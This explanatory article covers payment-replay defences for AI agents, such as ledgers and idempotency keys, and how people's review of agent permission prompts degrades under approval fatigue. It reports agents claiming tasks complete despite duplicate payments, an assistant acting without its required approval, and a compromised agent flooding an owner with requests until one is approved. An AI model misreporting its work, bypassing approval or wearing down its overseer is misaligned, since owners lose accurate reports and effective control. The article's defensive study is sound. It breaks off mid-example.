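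Once a request to pay Harlow Print reaches the bank, neither a snapshot nor a transaction can stop the payment. For services like this, EffectMatch can build the request itself from the approved outcome, send it through the only route that has the credential, and then read the result. If the result is wrong or the bank's reply never arrives, EffectMatch stops the tasks that depend on the payment and doesn't retry. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step each time, but the altered titles stayed in place.

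## Preventing one approval from being used twice

After the executor pays Harlow Print, the owner's signature on the approval is still valid, so a second copy of the approval would pass every signature check. Executors normally prevent this replay with three measures. The nonce in each approval lets the executor keep a list of the approvals it has used. An expiry time keeps that list short, because the executor rejects expired approvals and can remove them from the list. In one indivisible step, the executor checks that an approval is unused and marks it as used.

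Checking and marking the approval in a single step matters when two copies of a request arrive at the same moment. If the steps are separate, two workers can both find the approval unused before either marks it, and both will pay. Databases prevent this with *compare-and-swap*, an operation that changes a status only if it still has the expected value, so one worker succeeds and the other is refused.

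The executor must also keep its list of used approvals outside the agent's saved run, since restoring an earlier copy of the run can bring back a used approval. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a service that checked only signatures accepted such approvals, while one that kept its own record of used approvals rejected them.

### A new token for an old approval

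Even if all of this works, one approval can still lead to two payments. Suppose the owner confirms the payment once, the executor issues a single-use token, and the bank pays, but the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout and requests the payment again. The executor tracks only tokens, so it issues a new one, and the bank sends Harlow Print another 500 dollars even though each token was used only once.

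The digest doesn't prevent a second payment, because that payment is identical to the approved one. The precondition that the invoice is unpaid may not prevent it either. If the executor checks the firm's own books, it will find the invoice still open, because the firm never received confirmation of the first payment.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 500-dollar case and calls the problem *semantic replay*, where one authorization leads to more executions than the user allowed, even if nobody reuses a token. This can happen without an attacker. Agents retry after errors, revise their plans, hand work to other agents and restart after crashes, and any of these can produce another request. In ASU, a new proposal would at least go back to the owner's phone. But the owner hasn't seen a confirmation either, and might approve the second request thinking the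 first payment failed.

### How CapLease counts

CapLease, built by Xu and colleagues, counts uses of the owner's decision instead of uses of a token. It defines an authorization by its action, confirmation event and budget. The action consists of the user, the operation, all its arguments and its target, in canonical form. The confirmation event identifies one act of approval by the owner. The budget is the number of times the action may run, which is one for an invoice.

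For Harlow Print, the ledger might hold this record:

```
action:        owner, pay_invoice, 500.00 USD, H-2093, account ...4471
confirmation:  conf-61
budget:        1
record:        rec-207
status:        issued
```

The ledger allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. When the agent asks again after the timeout, the executor finds rec-207 and returns it instead of creating a new authorization. The record also lists the session, the task, the program allowed to execute the action and the policy version. These restrict where the approval is valid, but changing them doesn't create another authorization, so an agent that restarts in a new session can't use the approval to make a second payment.

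Each permitted use passes through three states:

1. *Issued*: the permission exists and nobody has used it.
2. *Prepared*: the executor has claimed the permission by compare-and-swap, before contacting the bank. The ledger has also computed a key by hashing the record identifier, the number of this use and the name of the tool.
3. *Committed*: the bank has returned a receipt with the same key, and the ledger has verified it.

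The prepared state lets the executor recover from a crash. Suppose the executor crashes just after contacting the bank. When it restarts, the payment is still marked as prepared, which doesn't show whether the money moved. The executor sends the same request with the same key, and a bank that recognizes the key returns the earlier result without paying again.

The owner can withdraw the approval while it is in the issued state. Withdrawal and preparation go through the same ledger, so whichever reaches it first takes effect. If the agent delegates the payment to a helper, the ledger deducts the helper's permission from the existing budget, so the two agents can't both spend the same budget.

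*AID-Guard* handles recovery in a similar way. It stores the outgoing request durably before sending it. After a crash, it either looks up the final result or repeats the exact request under the same identity. It never treats a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened.

### How the bank recognizes a retry

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but paying it is not, unless the service can recognize the second request as a repeat. An *idempotency key* makes this possible. According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result to later requests with the same key, even if it was a server error. If a later request has different parameters, Stripe returns an error instead.

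The service has to record the key and make the payment as one all-or-nothing operation, as Featonby explains from experience at Amazon in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021). Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave the key recorded but no payment made, or the reverse.

This works only if the retry carries the original key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns agent developers in *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* that a timestamp or random identifier generated at retry time defeats the mechanism. Language models are unreliable at preserving these keys because they write each request afresh. When Zheng and colleagues rewound an agent after a payment, it wrote a new reference number and the simulated bank paid again in all 10 trials.

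A model can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a timeout, the valid key and an invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time. CapLease avoids this choice by having the ledger compute the key.

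Some payment standards for agents make the idempotency key optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tamarin prover to check whether one payment request can have more than one effect. The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires a key for changes to a purchase through its ordinary web interface, but not through the Model Context Protocol. In the paper's model, repeating a request without a key could repeat both the payment and the order. Requiring the key, and storing it in the same step as the outcome, removed the problem. The result applies to the written specification, and a careful shop may already add the missing check. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin), a common web standard for such keys, was still a draft in October 2026.

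### The inequality and its assumptions

Xu and colleagues state their guarantee as a chain:

```
effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget
```

An issue is a permission that the ledger makes available, an admission is a permission that an executor has claimed, and an effect is an actual payment. With a budget of one, the chain from issue to admission to effect allows at most one payment, but each link depends on something different.

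| Link | What enforces it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| issues ≤ budget | One record per action and confirmation, with a count of permitted uses | Equivalent requests have the same canonical form, one decision always has the same confirmation identifier, and the ledger never loses an entry |
| admissions ≤ issues | Compare-and-swap from issued to prepared | The ledger treats simultaneous requests as if they came one at a time, and can verify who is asking |
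| effects ≤ admissions | The same key on every retry | The receiving service honors the key |

If only the last assumption fails, the ledger still admits one payment, but a retry after a lost confirmation may carry it out twice.

The chain only limits how many times the payment can happen. It doesn't guarantee that the payment happens or that the owner should have approved it. CapLease relies on an earlier check for that, and on accurate information about each tool. When the researchers mislabeled tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97.1% of 9,584 test cases.

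### How often agents ask twice

To find out how common repeat requests are, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each uncertain in one of four ways. With three repetitions, this made 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of them (39.8%), the agent submitted an equivalent request again.

| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
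|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. Something went wrong in every run, so the 39.8% is the rate of repeat requests after an uncertain outcome, which must be far higher than the rate in ordinary work. It also counts requests, not second payments. Asking again is often sensible, because the first payment may have failed. The harm occurs when an executor treats the repeat as a new payment request.

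A system that tracked only token identifiers rejected the used token every time, but it issued a new one for every repeat request. CapLease issued no new tokens for repeat requests.

The researchers then compared CapLease with SUDP and three other defenses on 282 workflows. Progent enforces rules about what an agent may do, PACT checks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. The table shows how often each kind of failure got through.

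| Defense | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three defenses aren't designed to count how many times an approval is used, which is why their figures are 100%. A developer would use CapLease together with one of them rather than as a replacement.

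The figure for SUDP depends on the test setup, in which the researchers allowed a second grant under the owner's original confirmation. But as Yu and colleagues describe SUDP, the owner uses the passkey for each operation, so a second request should go back to the owner. SUDP's real weakness here is probably the same as ASU's, which is that the owner gets no warning that the earlier payment may have gone through.

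Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted CapLease's processes in 12,000 test schedules, covering twelve possible crash points. No used approval became usable again, and no action ran more often than its budget allowed, as long as the receiving service honored the key. When they switched to a service that ignored keys, duplicates appeared if the crash came after the action took effect but before the receipt. Eight simultaneous attempts to use the same approval never produced an extra payment.

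CapLease completed all the legitimate uses in its budget tests and recovered every interrupted operation, so it did not get these perfect scores by refusing everything. It took 0.92 milliseconds on average. These results come from a prototype with a single trusted database, the setting where CapLease's assumptions are easiest to meet.

### Why an ordinary ledger did equally well

In CapLease, the executor receives a *manifest*, a copy of the authorization's terms with a code that reveals tampering. A plainer version, Server Ledger, keeps the terms on the server and gives the executor only a protected reference to the record. Its failure rates were zero, the same as CapLease's, because it uses the same records, states and keys. The manifest therefore adds nothing to replay protection.

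Developers can prevent an approval from being used twice by using a uniqueness rule in a database and a few careful status changes. A manifest is still useful when separate components need to read the terms. But a more elaborate token won't prevent reuse if the system doesn't record which decisions it has already carried out.

### Services that cannot recognize retries

When a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the payment went through before trying again. The best models already do this, but it doesn't reliably prevent duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. The six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs when the acknowledgement was lost, but in 56% when the first request was delayed and still on its way.

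Li proves that checking can't solve the second case unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a payment request times out and the list of payments is empty. The request may have vanished, or it may be stuck and reach the bank later, and the agent can't tell which. To complete the payment if the request has vanished, the agent must eventually send it again. But if the request is only stuck and the delay is long enough, the agent will see the same evidence and send it again too, so both requests will arrive.

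Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct single result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait gave that result in only 84% of runs. With the same unpredictable delays, allowing keys on every action and using software to attach them automatically gave the correct result in 94% of runs, in about a minute and a half of simulated time. None of the 432 runs in which an agent reused its original key on a delayed request produced a duplicate.

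Automatic retries, which many software libraries perform without reporting them to the model, cut the share of runs with the correct single result from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the owner might not learn of the duplicate from the agent.

For a service without keys, AWS tells developers to turn off retries. This prevents the executor from causing a duplicate, but the payment may never happen, leaving someone to sort it out with the bank. For a 500-dollar invoice, paying late usually costs less than paying twice. *EffectMatch*, the database system from the previous section, handles missing replies similarly.

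Services that accept keys keep them for a limited time. Chargebee, a billing service, treats a repeated key as a retry for only 30 minutes. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and Lead Bank keeps them for 48. If the executor crashes on Friday evening and nobody restarts it until Monday morning, the bank may treat its saved key as a new one. An executor should record when it first sent a request and, once the key may have expired, look for the payment instead of sending the request again.

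### Differently worded requests

The rule of one record per action works only if the ledger matches requests that mean the same thing, even when their details differ. An agent that repeats a request may, for example, fill in an optional field that it left out before. Xu and colleagues tested this matching on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects. With rules written for each tool, the system failed to match 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%, and it never matched a pair with different effects.

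CapLease checks that the owner's confirmation covers the exact action requested, so a request that looks different should need a new confirmation. A failed match therefore needn't cause a second payment, but the owner then sees what looks like a new request to pay an invoice they have already approved.

Zheng and colleagues suggest having a language model make the comparison when an agent resumes from an earlier point. The model would ignore details that normally change, such as request numbers, and compare those that reflect intent, such as the recipient and amount. Developers would then not have to write rules for every tool, but the researchers have not built this, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be deceived by one.

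### A ledger restored from a backup

CapLease's guarantee assumes that nobody returns the ledger to an earlier state. Suppose its server fails at noon and an administrator restores the previous night's backup. If the Harlow Print record was created that morning, the restore erases it but doesn't reverse the payment. A repeated request with the old confirmation would then create a new record with a new identifier, and therefore a new key, so the bank couldn't recognize it as a retry.

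If the backup does contain the record, still marked as issued, the ledger will compute the same key as before, and the bank can catch the duplicate for as long as it retains that key. A developer could extend this protection to missing records by deriving the record identifier from the action and the confirmation, which is close to AWS's advice to compute keys from an operation's inputs. The administrator should still compare the restored ledger with the bank's statement before resuming payments. Zheng and colleagues cite a real case, a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a product that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore.

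### When the owner wants to pay twice

A second identical payment is sometimes intentional, as when the owner buys two of the same gift card. A system that treats all identical requests as retries would block the second purchase. Featonby reports that Amazon decided against this approach because a customer who asks for two identical servers may want both. Amazon instead lets the caller give each intended operation its own identifier.

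Some designs for agents resemble the rule Amazon rejected. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time block it falls in. Two deliberate, identical purchases in the same block would get the same key, and the service would carry out only one. A retry in the next block would get a new key and could cause a second payment.

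CapLease uses the confirmation event to tell these cases apart. If the owner confirms a second purchase, the new confirmation gets its own record and budget. If the phone resends the first confirmation because of a poor connection, the resent confirmation must keep the same identifier, or one decision would produce two authorizations.

This works when the owner knows what happened to the first payment. An owner who approves again because the first attempt seems to have failed creates a second valid authorization, which CapLease will carry out. The approval screen could help by showing that the owner approved an identical payment ten minutes ago and that its outcome is still unknown.

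## How carefully people review repeated requests

The safeguards described so far don't help if the owner approves a bad request without reading it. An owner who gets one request a week will probably read it, but a developer working with a coding agent may get hundreds a day. People review requests less carefully as the number grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

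### Why attention declines

Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The danger rate is invented, but 200 prompts a day is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at "dozens or hundreds". At these rates, the developer sees a dangerous prompt about once every five days. Reading 1,000 prompts at ten seconds each takes almost three hours and leads to one justified refusal. A developer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and may not notice any difference until a command does damage.

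Careful reading seems pointless when harmful requests are rare, and repetition makes it harder. People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. After several hundred harmless prompts that look alike, a reviewer only glances at the next one.

Prompts also interrupt developers, usually while they are doing something else, and to judge one properly they have to stop and work out what the agent is trying to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

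Older systems had the same problem. Studies of Android's permission screens, including one by Felt and colleagues in 2012, found that users paid limited attention to them and understood them poorly. Later research on security warnings found that people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. Some login systems send a prompt to the user's phone, and attackers have triggered these prompts repeatedly until a tired user approved a login they had not started.

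### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 post, and 97% according to its August post. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click by reflex.

People may well approve repeated requests without reviewing them carefully, but the approval rate can't establish this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. Telling the two apart would require knowing which requests each refused. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect less care, better models or a different way of counting.

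Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of prompts to approve individual actions. This suggests that users are willing to refuse when they pay attention to a request. But plans are also easier to disagree with because they are in ordinary language and arrive at a natural pause, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants something changed.

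The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

### A test with one dangerous command

A direct test of how carefully people review requests has to include one they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Each tester saw one such prompt.

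The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reviews each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

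Adding these testers' judgment to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have passed both. In the earlier example, with one dangerous prompt every five days, a reviewer as careful as the testers would let one through about every six days, compared with about every 45 days for a reviewer as accurate as the classifier.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track changes in any one person's attention. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start.

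The 13.6% may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which would tend to make them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the post doesn't include how many harmless commands the real one would have blocked in the same sessions. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones, so it doesn't simply block everything. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

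Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the test in a post where it also announced that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers and promoted longer unattended runs. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any modest bias to explain. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the classifier beats a careful person. In an earlier post, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in the August post it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

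Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or the classifier, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

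### A test with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

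The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions. Nearly nine in ten allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would consider helpful. They blocked about two-thirds of the other six. They averaged about eight seconds per prompt, so the better result didn't require long study.

Several differences from Anthropic's test probably helped. More than a third of the actions were out of scope, so participants had reason to keep looking. The session had only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. Before starting, participants had judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which may have made them more alert. The experiment shows that ordinary people can review an agent's requests reasonably well under favorable conditions, but not which condition mattered most.

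Fewer prompts did not improve the decisions. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. In a third group, participants set rules in advance and answered about 11 prompts. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the rules had already settled some cases and Yan recruited part of the third group later. It's also possible that 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so removing some would bring little benefit.

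### How developers divide their attention

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests in their own work. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
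|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look more closely at writing, deleting or extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Nearly half of the survey's respondents say they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 13.6%. People tend to overstate their diligence, and the survey drew volunteers from professional networks and online communities, who may care more about permissions than most people do. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found the requests so similar that "after that, I stopped caring", while others blamed deadlines for their less careful reviews.

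Concentrating on deletions and surprises, as the last two rows of the table describe, is a sensible strategy for someone who can't read everything. It fails when a harmful command looks routine. One example is the build command that deletes source code in one project and only temporary files in another, because a developer who skims for the word "delete" has no reason to stop at it in either project.

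Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some tools learn what to ask about from a user's past answers. If the user approved requests because they were tired or rushed, such a tool would treat those careless approvals as lasting permission.

### When nobody reads the prompt

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which show what can happen when review breaks down. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub issue pages. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of them, while 49 demonstrate a way to cause harm and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

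Failures of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off all prompts. That is more than twice as many as the 31 reports, mentioned earlier, in which a prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports involved both.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals largely to fatigue, since users faced hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the reports how many users would have caught the problem if they had left the prompts on. Missing a problem can have serious consequences. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved a permanent loss, total or partial.

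### Reviewers over several months

The experiments lasted minutes or hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records to follow people for up to seven months as they reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten submissions, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

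Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines of code fell 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comments fell most among the reviewers who became more approving.

This could happen for at least three reasons. The reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had more to review and less time for each submission. Or they may have stopped looking as closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues think the cause was probably habit combined with a growing workload, partly because reviewers who had only gained trust should have kept inspecting as thoroughly as before.

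That argument isn't decisive, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly inspect its work less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The submissions didn't get smaller over the period, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the companies updated their agents during those months, and the researchers didn't measure whether the code improved. Counting the defects that reviewers let through would help settle the question.

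### Warnings and better displays

If people stop paying attention, a designer might try to regain it with a warning. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 participants, who each completed three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had secretly manipulated the agents to give harmful or misleading results. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

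Some participants saw a single notice at the start, others a small reminder beside every reply, and others an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. They noticed something wrong 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0% of the time, respectively. With the single notice, only 2.7% could also say what the problem was. The interrupting alert helped most in tasks where the result was easy to check:

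| Task | Noticed with a single notice | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, and each figure in the last column comes from a few dozen people at most, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The participants were also judging an agent's output, not answering approval prompts. The result is still relevant to prompts because the alert appeared only when something was suspicious. An approval prompt before every command interrupts just as much but gives the user no reason to think any particular command is different.

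Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw the reminders or alerts and still missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Technical experts noticed slightly fewer problems than other participants. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts checking the quality of the work and taking the agent's honesty for granted.

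Making the agent's work easier to inspect has also had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In one task, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

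Effort alone doesn't guarantee a useful check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

Human supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) looked at website designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Supervising an agent helped people avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, sometimes even though they didn't recognize the manipulation. But they had to split their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, which tired them and made them less aware of the manipulation.

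### Deliberate flooding

A compromised agent can exploit the owner's fatigue by sending requests until the owner approves one. A limit on how often the agent may ask would protect against this. Binding, a trusted display and a nonce don't, because each request can be new, accurate and correctly formed.

Kodathala and colleagues built five limits into ASU:

| Limit | Default setting | What it prevents |
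|---|---|---|
| Pending requests per session | One | A queue of requests that the owner clears in a hurry |
| Merging duplicates | Identical retries become one request | Repeated copies of the same question |
| Rate limit | Six calls a minute per session | Rapid bursts of requests |
| Pending requests per user | Three across all sessions | Avoiding the session limit by opening more sessions |
| Lockout | After three refusals | Asking until the owner gives in |

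Some of these limits also spare the owner needless prompts when an honest agent retries. But an owner who refuses three badly prepared payments will lock out an agent that was only making mistakes, and someone then has to restore its access.

In tests with a simulated approver, flooding the approver with requests succeeded every time without limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 trials, and they depend on the approver's assumed error rates. The cap across sessions could not help in these tests because the attack stayed within one session.

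Simple arithmetic shows why the limits leave so much risk. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts a harmful request 20% of the time, and the executor locks the agent out after the third refusal. The agent gets up to three chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

```
1 − 0.8³ = 0.488
```

or about 49%. Locking the agent out after one refusal would reduce this to 20%, but would also stop honest agents far more often. No limit can bring the risk below the approver's error rate on a single request. For an approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who accepted 86% of dangerous commands, an attacker would seldom need a second request.

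## Ways to ask less often

If people review requests less carefully as they receive more, developers can try sending fewer. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems in April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let them write rules. None relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By August, Claude Code came close to relying on a model alone by default for most subscribers.

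Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and recorded when each one asked.

| Agent | When it asked the user | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, for actions in its remote browser | Set any permissions for that browser |
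| Claude chatbot | Before most actions marked "Needs approval" | Turn off the model that made exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Before using a folder, for example | Withdraw access to the folder afterwards |
| Codex | By default, with review by a model as an option | Choose model review for some tools only |

Michael and Roesner concluded that the agents they tested tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users could barely control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its email tool was set to "Needs approval". OpenAI says agent mode asks for confirmation before purchases, but in these tests it opened Gmail without asking. The researchers could see only what a user sees, and some of these products have changed since.

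Developers have four main ways to avoid both extremes. They can sort actions by how much harm they could do, let one approval cover similar actions, ask for approval of a whole plan, or have a program rather than a person approve actions.

### Sorting actions by harm

A business could sort its agent's actions by whether it can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Rule |
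|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a vendor | Yes | Little | Run |
| Pay a known vendor 40 dollars | Rarely | Small | Run, up to a limit |
| Pay an account for the first time | Rarely | Possibly large | Ask |
| Delete the accounting records | Only from a backup | Severe | Refuse |

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU to work roughly this way. It assigns each tool to a class such as read, send, pay or delete, and each class has a default of running, asking or refusing. Certain details, such as a new recipient or an amount above a threshold, then trigger a request for approval. Anthropic uses similar tiers in Claude Code's auto mode. File reads and searches run freely, as do edits inside the project, because developers can review those edits in the version history. Terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to further review.

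Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and 62% when none did. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, of which 25 percentage points came from actions that the rules allowed without a prompt. Fewer prompts made the approver more reliable but left more decisions to the rules. The policies ranked differently depending on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, so these numbers don't show which policy is best.

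Whether an action can be undone can depend on circumstances that a fixed rule doesn't account for. One common Git command discards all uncommitted changes, which is harmless if there are none. Anthropic now shows its automated reviewer the state of the project before such a command runs. It also checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code.

Someone also has to sort the tools into categories, and a mistake affects every later use of the tool. Yan had a language model label tools from their names and descriptions. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model's main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time. In a simulation where users banned one category of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools in that category. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in many of its errors.

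### Rules that users write

Users could also decide which kinds of action need approval. Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated assistant compared this with approving every action and with letting a model handle the routine ones. The 35 participants who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

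These rules gave the weakest protection. The table shows what happened under each rule to the assistant's seven out-of-scope actions (245 attempts across the 35 participants).

| Participant's rule | Out-of-scope attempts | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the simulated day. Of the 148 actions that ran, they had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

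It is less clear why they approved more than the other groups did. Even counting the requests their "never" rules removed as refusals, 60% of the out-of-scope actions ran, more than in either of the other groups. Participants may have assumed their rules had already filtered out anything bad, but the study didn't test this.

A "never" rule for reading private data would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts without interfering with the task, since both were out of scope. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Their caution about fixed rules is understandable, because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and a ban on spending would have blocked a taxi they had requested.

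These participants answered fewer prompts, but their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. The rules would probably save time over weeks of use. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected. Yan suggests showing people examples of what "ask" will send back to them, offering narrower rules for particular recipients, and giving reversible actions a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

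### Standing permissions

A standing permission is narrower than a rule about all spending, because it starts from one action that the owner has seen. Suppose the owner approves a 100-dollar payment to a courier in ASU and ticks "allow similar". The executor might build this permission:

```
tool:      send_payment                           fixed
payee:     Larch Couriers, account ending 2256    fixed
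currency:  USD                                    fixed
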